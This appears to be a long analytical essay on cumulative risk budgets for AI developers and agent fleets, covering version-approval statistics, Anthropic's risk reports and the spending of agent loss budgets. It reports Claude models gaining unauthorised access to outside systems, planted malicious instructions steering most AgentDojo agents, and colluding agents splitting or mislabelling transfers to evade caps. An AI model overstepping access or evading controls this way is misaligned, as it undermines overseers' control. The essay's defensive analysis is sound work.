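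In simulations with known gains and losses, the flat 5% test made at least one wrong approval in 3.4% to 4.0% of trials, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the budget. Nearly all the extra errors were approvals of changes that had no effect. The flat test approved a harmful change in at most one of the 2,000 trials in each setting. The budget also blocked useful changes. In one setting with small gains, it approved an average of 0.32 per trial, compared with 1.30 for the flat test.

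A better statistical test could have recovered only part of that loss, because Wu and colleagues capped each decision at 512 observations. With that cap, the best possible test would detect a gain of 0.10 about 73% of the time at an allowance of 5%, but only 15% of the time at the tenth allowance in the table. A developer that adopts a shrinking schedule without collecting more evidence will reject most of its good versions.

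The method was also tested on a real image classifier, in two decisions about whether to replace a parent version with a new candidate. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than its parent over 25,000 comparisons, and it passed. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the test there were 401 images that only the candidate got right and 405 that only its parent got right, so the parent was kept. On 12,804 images held back until the end, the rejected version was better by 0.04 points. The procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes over a long run.

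These results only modestly favor a lifetime budget over a flat test. The budget's main advantage is its lifetime guarantee, but Wu and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not hold after the budget is restarted unless a separate argument supports it. A developer that started a new 5% budget every January could have up to a 40% chance of a wrong approval within ten years if the years were independent, and up to 50% otherwise, by the union bound. The guarantee also needs a new argument if the developer changes the scoring rule or users start asking different questions.

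### Whether approvals must dry up

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a common kind of gate can't keep approving useful changes forever while total risk stays finite. The gate is a classifier that measures some features of each proposed update and accepts or rejects it. Let δₙ be the probability that it accepts an unsafe update at decision n, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that total risk stays limited, and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never ends.

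The difficulty comes from overlap. If some unsafe updates look like safe ones, the gate can accept fewer unsafe updates only by also turning away safe ones. A standard inequality gives

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β below 1,

where C and β depend on how far apart safe and unsafe updates are in the gate's measurements. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, and the measurements don't separate the two groups too sharply, the right-hand side also has a finite sum. The expected number of useful approvals is then finite too.

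Suppose the measurements for safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves, one standard deviation apart, and the gate uses the schedule in the table. The best possible gate accepts 17% of safe updates at the first decision, 1% at the tenth and 0.07% at the 60th. Even if every update is safe, it will approve an average of about 0.6 updates in total. Scrivens gives a more generous example, in which the values of δₙ may add up to 1 over a million decisions. The ceiling is then 87 useful approvals, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that could prove half of the safe updates safe.

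The theorem does not cover every schedule. If δₙ shrinks as slowly as 1/(n ln² n), its sum is still finite, and Scrivens accepts that the best classifier could then keep approving useful updates forever, though very slowly.

The more important assumption is that the gate's tests are equally informative about every update. Scrivens's main theorem uses the same two distributions at every decision, and an extension lets them change but sets a fixed limit on how much they can differ. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own method. Suppose no test result is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as it would be for one that is no better. Candidate k then passes with probability at most Cαₖ, so the expected number of approvals over all time is at most Cδ. This means approvals must eventually stop, but C can be as large as 2^512 with 512 yes-or-no observations per test,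 which makes the limit useless for predicting when.

Collecting more evidence for each decision removes this ceiling. With n independent examples, the two bell curves move √n times as far apart, measured in standard deviations, and C grows without limit. The earlier table shows how little growth is needed, from 236,000 comparisons at the first test to 368,000 at the tenth. A gate can therefore keep a 90% chance of approving each gain of 0.01 while its total error stays below 5% for ever. The theorem supports a claim only about gates with a fixed amount of information, which is narrower than Scrivens's conclusion that safety gates for self-improving AI should use verification instead of classification.

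Approvals can still stop for two reasons. First, if gains shrink, the evidence needed grows with 1/μ², so a gain of 0.001 at the tenth test takes 37 million comparisons. Second, more examples help only if they reveal the difference between a safe version and an unsafe one. If an unsafe version misbehaves only after a trigger that no test contains, a million ordinary examples separate it from a safe version no better than one does, and Scrivens's limit applies in full.

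In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) reports companion experiments that also suggest evidence is the bottleneck. Scrivens tested 18 classifiers as gates for a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and none met both conditions. One deep network classified all its training examples correctly, but over 200 updates its rates of wrong approval added up to 52 and its rates of right approval to only 66. Another gate, retrained as data came in, rejected everything after the 42nd update. But a gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition by definition, so most of these failures don't test the theorem. Scrivens also compared three gates from safe reinforcement learning, first with partial simulations of each update and then with full ones. With full simulations, wrong approvals fell from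 17 and 54 to zero for two of the gates, which still approved 37 and 78 useful updates, while the third gate did worse.

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that proves small changes are safe. If the robot stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the network's parameters by one unit moves the robot's path by at most L, any change smaller than m/L is safe. The gate never approves an unsafe update, provided L is correct and the robot meets only the situations on the list. To move the parameters beyond that limit, the system has to measure m and L again at a new starting point, so this method also needs new evidence.

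For language models, this proof becomes an estimate. In a test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied it by five as a safety margin. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its normal value. All 50 changes inside the limit passed, which by the rule of three is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. Nobody has a formula comparable to perplexity for whether an assistant will help someone attack a crowd.

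### Decline through tolerable steps

A developer's models can also get worse over successive versions even if the developer makes no testing errors. Many approval rules allow a new version to be slightly worse in some respect, because no update improves everything. If each version only has to be nearly as good as the last, small losses can add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this problem *bio-creep*.

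Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how individually acceptable updates can add up to worse diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose. Each version the simulated manufacturer proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was acceptable, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

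When the policy compared each candidate only with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% over about nine updates. When candidates had to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, both measures stayed near 78%. Comparing candidates only with the original version also worked here, but it failed in another simulation in which the software first improved and later alternated between better and worse. The original scored 69.7% on both measures, so almost any candidate could pass. That policy ended at 74.9%, while the policies that compared candidates with every approved version ended at 79.9%.

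The invented assistant could decline in the same way. If the developer lets the rate of moderate failures rise by up to 10% with each update, 100 failures a day can become 177 after six updates and more than 30,000 after 60. If it instead compares each candidate with the best version so far, the limit stays at 110. Wu and colleagues' rule allows no loss on the score it tests, so that score can't fall while the guarantee holds, but anything the score leaves out can still get worse, including the rate of severe failures.

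Feng and colleagues also control testing errors, but only within a moving window. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 decisions was at most 0.2, and the policy regained its allowance for errors as old decisions left the window. The assistant's developer makes 15 decisions in two and a half years, so the expected number of bad approvals could reach 2.4 over 30 years. A window that never dropped old decisions would prevent that, but it would make approvals too rare. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between. That seems a sensible compromise for an AI developer too, as long as the reviewers compare the current version with the best earlier ones and not just the previous one.

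These policies did poorly in a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing. The follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the original error guarantee requires all data to come from one unchanging distribution. An assistant's users change what they ask from month to month, so its developer would have to rerun old versions on current questions instead of relying on their old scores.

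### How much of the old record counts

By the rule of three, 6 billion interactions without a severe failure put the old version's failure probability below 1 in 2 billion. Discarding that evidence with each new version seems wasteful if the new one is probably an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out what an assessor may then claim about the new version in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). Their typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its emergency shutdown software.

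The assessor states how sure they are that the old system's failure probability is below some level, and how sure they are that the new system is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues then report the most pessimistic result from all the sets of detailed beliefs consistent with these two. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 89%. In the remaining 11% of cases the new system might fail every time, so its expected failure probability before any testing could be as high as 11%.

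| Tests the new system passes | Worst-case expected failure probability | The same, if the assessor is also 50% sure the old system has no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 213 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

A thousand successful tests remove most of the doubt, but no number of tests gets the middle column below 1 in 1,000. The assessor has said only that the new system is no worse than the old one, and that the old one is better than 1 in 1,000, so both could be exactly at that level. The last column can go lower because a faultless old system implies a faultless replacement. That belief can be reasonable for a short shutdown program, but it is hard to defend for a language model, which picks its words partly at random and gets some medicine questions wrong every day.

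The same formula gives a rough answer for the assistant. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the old version's severe failure probability is below 1 in 2 billion, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The developer then needs about 2 billion interactions without a severe failure to bring the new version's worst case close to the same level. Collecting them takes 20 days, during which users bear the risk. That level is still 50 times the true rate in the example.

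Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to apply the whole range of estimates for the old system to the new one and update it with new tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. If the old system was poor, the new one may have improved just enough to pass the tests, so passing them is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In one of their examples, the old system has an average failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. After the new system passes 100,000 tests, the cautious estimate of its failure probability is about three times the estimate from the simpler method.

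The argument then depends on the 90%. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has put a number on this belief in practice. For ordinary bug fixes they suggest 50% as a cautious figure, because programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. A release test provides some evidence about average quality, but it can't rule out that severe failures have become more common. Passing at a 2.5% error allowance also doesn't make the developer 97.5% sure of an improvement, because that depends on how many of its candidates are bad, too.

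The same reasoning applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work. A new version of the assistant would change the system, and users would probably change their questions too, so the developer should expect evidence from the old version to carry over less well than in the driving example.

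The belief that new conditions are no harder can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues cite the guidance unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5. Ariane 5 flew a different path, the unit's software failed within a minute of the first launch in 1996, and the rocket was lost.

### Versions that stay in use

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong approval by giving the new version to a few users first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this approach might justify approving an aircraft. Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before approval might number only 1,000. At the start, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, not in all the later flights. If that period passes without failures, it supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.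 *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that applies this idea to self-driving cars and sets a cautious limit on the risk over each coming period.

The argument depends on some initial confidence that the software has no dangerous fault. Without it, a version that has completed n interactions with no severe failures could, by the rule of three, still average three such failures in the next n. To keep that average below 0.01, the next stage could be only 1/300 the size of all earlier stages combined. The assistant's developer would learn more from a small launch by watching moderate failures. With 1% of the traffic, a version ten times worse than the old one would produce about ten moderate failures a day instead of one. If its severe failure rate were also ten times higher, a week at that traffic level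 would have only a 0.07% chance of revealing the increase.

During a gradual launch, the ledger needs a separate line for each version. Suppose the old version handles 90 million interactions a day at the usual moderate rate of one failure per million, and the new one handles 10 million at three times that rate. The total is 120 failures a day, only 20% more than if the old version handled every interaction, so the developer has to split the total by version to see how much worse the new one is. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that operators of a mixed fleet must ensure the versions interact safely. For example, an agent running the old version might leave notes that the new version misreads. Adding up the versions' separate failure rates would miss this kind of failure because it only happens when they interact.

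Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses its main remedy for a wrong approval, which is to restore the previous version. If the six versions from one year were all published and each still handled 10 million interactions a day at year's end, they would add 60 million a day to the assistant's own 100 million. People could keep using a wrongly approved version indefinitely, so the decision to publish should have its own, much smaller error budget.

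The developer could also wait until a version has completed its 60 days on the company's servers before publishing its weights. That would at least catch a jump in moderate failures. But the hosted version ran behind a filter and a review team, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without either. Reusing an old record requires assuming that the new surroundings are no more dangerous than the old, and the developer can't assume that here.

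## Ledgers for AI models and agents

A developer that wanted to keep a risk ledger could build on the regular assessments Anthropic publishes of the catastrophic risk from its models. It could also use the budgets several research groups have designed, which block an AI agent's next action once a running total gets too high.

### What risk reports add up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic (2026). The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a *coverage date* no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model and any internally used model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those covered in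 earlier reports.

Such a report covers all of the company's models together, but only at one moment. Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards for each threat, as well as the overall risk. The policy's four main sections set no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and they don't require Anthropic to add up the risk over a year or over successive versions.

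Some rules do carry information from one report to the next. Each report must explain noteworthy cases where safeguards differed from the previous report's description, and review decisions to use certain new models internally between reports. Anthropic should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes to its safeguards don't significantly increase risk. Since each report describes the safeguards anew, small increases in risk could still build up over several reports, as in bio-creep.

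Under the policy's standard for known types of chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make individual users or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose the invented assistant raised each user's yearly probability of causing such harm by one in a billion. Few people would call that significant, but across 20 million users it adds up to an added 2% chance of such harm each year.

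Anthropic gives its risk ratings in words. In an update on Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organisations, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), with a coverage date of 15 July, followed a few months later. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". This rating covers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation acts against its developer's intentions and makes a later catastrophe more likely.

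Probabilities expressed in words are hard to combine. The August report argues that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". To estimate the remaining risk, a reader has to multiply the chance of such misalignment by the chance that mitigation fails. If "very unlikely" means between 0.1% and 1%, and "somewhat likely" means between 60% and 80%, the remaining risk is between 0.02% and 0.4%. Verbal ratings are no easier to add up over time, so a reader can't tell whether ten consecutive ratings of "low" would amount to a low risk over several years.

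METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards or the training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found a low catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both verdicts are about the models of one date, and a rating that is low mainly because a model lacks some ability doesn't carry over to a more capable version. A ledger should therefore record the reason for each estimate next to the number.

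METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers more companies. It assesses the risk of "rogue deployment" by AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a stated period of four weeks. Stating the period makes it possible to estimate the cumulative risk over a longer one. For example, if the risk were 0.1% in every four-week period, it would be about 1.3% over a year.

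Other frameworks start from the individual model. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for what a model can do and tie safeguards to them. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for a safety report on each model they bring to market, and for estimates, in numbers or words, of the probability and severity of the most serious risks. To turn a capability threshold or a report on one model into a yearly total of risk, a developer would still need to know how much people use the model and what else is running at the same time.

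### Real counts and their denominators

Developers sometimes publish figures that could go straight into a ledger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

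To find such cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, or about 1 in 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as serious. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000, and missed the fourth because the list of transcripts was incomplete.

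The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,600. The higher one is the better guide to the next cybersecurity test, because the larger search was deliberately broad and included many transcripts where such an incident was unlikely. All four incidents also came from tests built by one outside partner, so a ledger should list them under a shared cause. Fixing the configuration might prevent every similar case, whereas unrelated incidents would each need their own fix.

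A second figure is the number of chats that ran without a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. According to the blog post about the report, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for this category.

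In the event tree for the invented assistant, losing the filter makes an attack 100 times as likely. If the assistant handled 133 million interactions without it, they would add 0.13 expected severe failures, the same number as four months of normal service. Contractors are much less likely than the public to include an attacker, so Anthropic's added risk was probably far smaller. But a ledger based on the assumption that the filter was running would have recorded only a hundredth of the risk of each interaction. A ledger therefore needs checks that each safeguard is actually running and a way to correct past entries.

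### Charging for actions that nobody can undo

Risk is in one respect easier to budget for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's answer does harm only when somebody acts on it, usually out of the developer's sight, but software can intercept an agent's payment or file deletion before it happens. The *irreversibility budget*, which Mohammadi designed with Laurent Bindschaedler, relies on such interception to limit the total loss a group of agents can cause.

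The charge for an action is a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and other remedies. In the main example, agents buy goods, and the organisation can recover 75% of an order's value on average. The share it loses varies but is below 52% in 95% of cases, so the system charges 52% of the order's value. For a $50,000 order, the charge is $26,000, although the average loss is $12,500.

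Trusted software, not the agent, determines how much risk to record for each action. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, then looks up the amount in specifications that people have written and audited. If it can't identify the type, it records the highest amount for any type that fits. A hijacked agent therefore can't lower the recorded risk of a final payment by describing it as refundable.

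Each agent has an account, as do its workflow and the organisation that owns it. Before an action, the system *reserves* the charge in all three accounts at once, or refuses the action if any account would go over its limit. After the action goes through, the system *confirms* the charge. If the agent drops the action or successfully reverses it, the system *cancels* the charge and returns the amount.

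Reservations matter because many agents act at the same moment. Suppose the organisation's account stands at $230,000 against a limit of $250,000, and two agents each want to place an order that carries a $15,000 charge. If they only checked the balance, both would see enough room, and the total would reach $260,000. With reservations, the first order raises the balance to $245,000, and the system refuses the second.

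A person can still approve a refused action. The charge then goes into a separate account for exceptions without changing the limit, so the record shows how much extra risk people chose to accept.

### Fifty purchasing agents

In the example, an organisation has 50 agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. It is willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day. When one supplier's price jumps, all the agents decide to buy. If each placed one order for the full $50,000, they would spend $2.5 million and lose $625,000 on average, which is 2.5 times the limit, even though every order would be within the rules. The irreversibility budget would allow nine such orders, with charges totalling $234,000, and refuse the tenth.

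Mohammadi simulated a more varied version 300 times, with a typical order of about $15,000. For 5% of the simulated period, each agent was 100 times as likely as usual to propose an order. When the system checked each order only against the agent's own limits, losses exceeded the organisation's limit in every run and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With the shared budget, losses stayed within the organisation's limit in all 300 runs, so the probability of exceeding it is below 1.3%, with 95% confidence.

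| Agents | Average loss with separate checks | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The shared budget leaves about half of the limit unused because the average loss on an order is 25% of its value, while the charge is 52%. If 32 orders of $15,000 each fill the budget, their charges total $249,600, but their combined loss averages $120,000. If the losses are independent, the total stays below about $140,000 in 95% of cases. Adding up the charges allows for every order going badly at once, much as adding up epsilons does for privacy losses. An equivalent of advanced composition could therefore permit more orders, but only if the losses were independent.

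Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all buying when observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were reported immediately, and at 2.2 times when they were reported after a delay as long as the burst of buying. An AI developer that waits for reports of harm before restricting a model would face the same problem, perhaps with longer delays.

The separate checks also let through all of a $1.5 million transfer when colluding agents split it into pieces below their individual caps. The shared budget stopped the transfer after $459,000, however small the pieces were. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount that got through to $200,000.

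### The price in blocked work

The budget keeps losses down by refusing orders, including some that would have been good purchases. All routine orders before the burst went through, but only 14% of orders in the burst did. Afterwards, the agents could buy very little until the budget was renewed. A budget half as large still let through 93% of routine orders. Doubling the original budget let through more of the burst, but losses exceeded the organisation's limit in 33% of runs.

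When one rogue workflow drained the shared budget, a normal workflow got only 48% of its orders through. Nested accounts that capped each workflow at 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. Allowing 50 approved exceptions per period restored 93% of the work after a burst, but added $75,000 of exposure, or 30% of the limit. An organisation that can't afford to lose more than $250,000 would therefore need to set its ordinary budget lower to leave room for exceptions.

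Renewing the budget also has a drawback. Attackers who spread their orders over three periods got 72% of them through, because each renewal gave them a new allowance. As with leaked information, a reset is safe only if nothing carries over from one period to the next.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees that the charges stay within the limit, but whether the losses also stay within it depends on how accurate the charges are. When charges were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When they were four times the correct amount, the agents could carry out only 5% of the business they proposed. An organisation would soon notice overcharging because most work would stop, but it might not notice undercharging until it had lost the money.

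When some actions were refundable and others final, separate charges for different types of action let agents carry out 1.8 times as much business on the same budget as a limit on the total value of orders did. But when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

A subtler failure occurred when the event that made all the agents buy also made their orders harder to reverse, cutting the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Orders worth $480,000 fill the budget at the usual charge, but with 25% recovery they lose $360,000 on average. In the simulation, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger showed nothing wrong. Raising the charges during the burst fixed this only if the system reacted almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the burst, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and with a delay of a fifth,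 the new charges made no difference.

Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public test collections, τ-bench and AgentDojo, to find out how often agents act together. Actions with outside effects, such as payments, refunds and deletions, made up 22% of the agents' tool calls. In τ-bench, where several agents had attempted the same task, the task largely determined which of these actions they took. In AgentDojo, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted malicious instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action.

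The AgentDojo result is more informative, because agents with identical tasks would be expected to act alike. It suggests that one malicious document could trigger a whole fleet of agents. Neither collection shows whether losses become harder to recover when agents act together, which is what made the ledger fail in the simulation.

The simulation's figures depend on the settings Mohammadi chose, so they show that separate checks can fail badly, but not how often this happens in real companies. The tests left out refunds, which would have freed some of the budget, so they probably overstate how much work gets blocked. They probably overstate safety too, because the normal charges came from a loss distribution that was known exactly. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds on one machine, although a real system would also have to save each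 entry and coordinate between machines.

The 95% cut-off is a more serious problem for rare catastrophes. An action with a 4% chance of losing $10 million and a 96% chance of losing nothing has a charge of zero, because it loses nothing in at least 95% of cases. Twenty such actions also have a total charge of zero, but if they are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one loses $10 million.

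Mohammadi acknowledges that such charges can add up to less than the combined risk, and points to *expected shortfall* as an alternative. This is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or $8 million for the action above. For a failure as rare as the assistant's severe one, expected shortfall at this level is 20 times the expected loss, so the developer might as well charge the expected count directly.

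### Three other budgets for AI systems

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, treats each of an agent's actions as a small insurance risk and charges it against a reserve. The charge is a cautious estimate of how much worse the action could turn out than a fixed safe alternative, such as drafting a payment for a person to approve. If the charge exceeds the remaining reserve, the agent may have to take the safe alternative. The reserve should cover the losses from any sequence of actions except with a small probability. Chen divides that probability among the decisions, much as a release error budget does.

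Chen bases prices on seven classes of action, three of which are free: reading data, adding data, and payments below a set cap. A million refunds of $20 would therefore cost $20 million without drawing on the reserve. Chen cites a companion paper for a proof that an agent can't gain by splitting up an action under one contract. That would help against a large refund disguised as small ones, but perhaps not against many separate small refunds. In Chen's tests, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority varied by a factor of 22 across four settings, so one business could not safely copy another's budget.

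*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits the risk within a single workflow. At each step, the system samples several possible outcomes and scores them using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages the scores, giving the worst outcomes the most weight, and checks whether the result fits within the risk budget left over from earlier steps. When attackers put malicious instructions directly into the agent's input, the method cut their success rate against Llama 3 70B from 88% to 44%, without reducing performance when there was no attack.

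That defence is useful, but the remaining failure rate is far too high for a budget for severe harm. If the system sampled ten outcomes per step, it would also miss a 1-in-100 disaster 90% of the time.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) gives separate budgets to a system's datasets, hardware and models. A statistical model monitors the system's behavior, estimates how much expected harm each component contributes, and restricts the use of components to keep the total acceptable. The formal condition limits only the total, so the models could exceed their budget if the datasets stayed far enough below theirs.

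CENTRY is the only one of these designs that tracks a system through software updates and new data, which would suit a developer that releases a new version every 60 days. But Banerjee and Raju accept that a system's behaviour alone may not show which component caused a failure. If the hypothetical assistant gives a wrong dose, for example, the training data may contain the error, or the model may have garbled correct data.

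| Design | What it charges for | Who sets the charge | What the limit guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility budget | Loss left after recovery, for each action | Audited specifications and a pricing service outside the agent | Total charges across an organisation's agents stay within the limit |
| Insurance-style pricing | Possible extra loss compared with a safe alternative, for each action | A fixed contract | The reserve covers losses, except with a preset probability |
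| Tail-risk limit | The worst estimated outcomes of each step | Fixed rules and a language model | The estimated risk fits within one workflow's budget |
| Component budgets | Expected harm from datasets, hardware and models | A statistical model of the system's behaviour | The total stays within the budget, if the stated assumptions hold |

### A sample ledger entry

The developer of the invented assistant can't price every failure in dollars, because some harms, such as an attack on a crowd, have no agreed price. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, sensibly suggest counting only failures that do have one, such as a refund issued by mistake, as running costs. For each kind of severe harm, the developer instead sets a maximum probability, which no amount of useful work can justify exceeding. These limits apply to a single request, so the developer still has to multiply by exposure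 to estimate cumulative risk.

The entry below describes the assistant at the end of the eighth day of the year, running a version that went live on the first day. The developer has set yearly limits of 40,000 moderate failures and 0.01 expected severe failures, which is about a 1% chance of a severe failure during the year.

| Field | Moderate failure | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure class | Wrong answer about a medicine that makes a user ill | Practical help that lets somebody attack a crowd |
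| Time window | Calendar year | Calendar year |
| Version | First version of the year, all traffic | First version of the year, all traffic |
| Exposure so far | 800 million interactions | 800 million interactions |
| Estimate per interaction | 1 in 1 million, from reviewed conversations | 1 in 100 billion, from the event tree |
| Upper bound | About 1.1 in 1 million | 1 in 11 billion |
| Charged so far | 800 | 0.008 |
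| Yearly limit | 40,000 | 0.01 |
| Shared causes | Same weights and medical reference data in every copy | Same weights and filter; both classifiers in the filter learned from the same examples |
| Owner | Head of medical safety | An executive outside the product team who can restrict the service |
| Action at the limit | Answer questions about doses only from checked sources | Refuse all requests on the affected subjects |

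The developer has to decide in advance which estimate to count against the limit, because a developer that chose after seeing the total would be tempted to pick the estimate that kept the service running. At the best estimate, the assistant reaches the limit for the severe failure at the end of day 10. The practice in reactor regulation is to use the mean of the uncertainty range. In the event tree that mean was 0.68 attacks a year, and the assistant would reach the limit on day 6. At the upper bound, it would have passed the limit early on day 2.

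The upper bound for the severe failure comes from the uncertainty in the event tree, because the live record can't provide a useful one. By the rule of three, a record with no failures, however long, still allows for up to three expected failures over the same exposure, so no assistant could meet a limit of 0.01 using the live record.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any deployment plans that depend on it. That process works for a report every few months, but the hypothetical assistant uses a tenth of its yearly limit every day. The owner of the severe entry therefore needs the authority to restrict the service within hours, without waiting for the next report.

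Delay also makes it harder to stay within the limit. At the start of the year, the developer could have done so by making severe failures about 36 times rarer. After eight days, only 0.002 is left for the other 357 days, so severe failures would have to become about 180 times rarer. Restoring the previous version would be enough only if severe failures were about 180 times rarer with that version than with the current one.

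## How risk budgets go wrong

An organisation can set a risk limit, count every use against it and stay within it, and still end up with more risk than anyone intended. This has happened with satellites, personal data, space flight and bank trading, for different reasons each time.

### A limit per satellite, and more satellites

A limit on the risk from each unit controls the total risk only while the number of units stays small. Since 2001, US government guidelines have set a maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 that a space object falling back to Earth injures or kills someone. The limit applies to each object separately, so if 10,000 satellites re-enter in a year, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties is one, even though every operator has complied.

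In 2020, Congress asked the FAA to study the risk from the growing number of satellites. The FAA's *Report to Congress Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023) assumed that 12 planned constellations, or large groups of satellites, would be complete by 2035. The largest was Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. If debris from Starlink satellites survived re-entry, 28,000 hazardous fragments would fall worldwide each year. The expected number of casualties on the ground would rise from 0.07 in 2021 to 0.6, which is about a 45% chance of at least one casualty in the year. Debris would also bring down an aircraft about once in 1,400 years.

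SpaceX replied that its satellites burn up completely. According to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*, it objected that the estimate relied on a 23-year-old study of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up. *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt* adds that more than 350 Starlink satellites had already come down with no reports of debris reaching the ground. The FAA had attributed over 85% of the expected risk to Starlink, but had already written that the increase in risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right. The 350 re-entries are weak evidence that it is. By the rule of three, they are consistent with as many as 1 satellite in 117 dropping debris that somebody finds and reports, and most debris falls into the sea, where it is unlikely to be found.

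In August 2024, a 2.5 kg piece of aluminium was found on a farm in Saskatchewan. Starlink traced it to one of its satellites and acknowledges that the standard NASA and European tools had both predicted the part would burn up. A rocket fault had left that satellite and others in too low an orbit, and some fell without tumbling, so they broke up below the altitude used in the tools. Starlink has since corrected its models. It puts the casualty risk from its latest design at less than 1 in 100 million per satellite, and has begun steering satellites towards open ocean.

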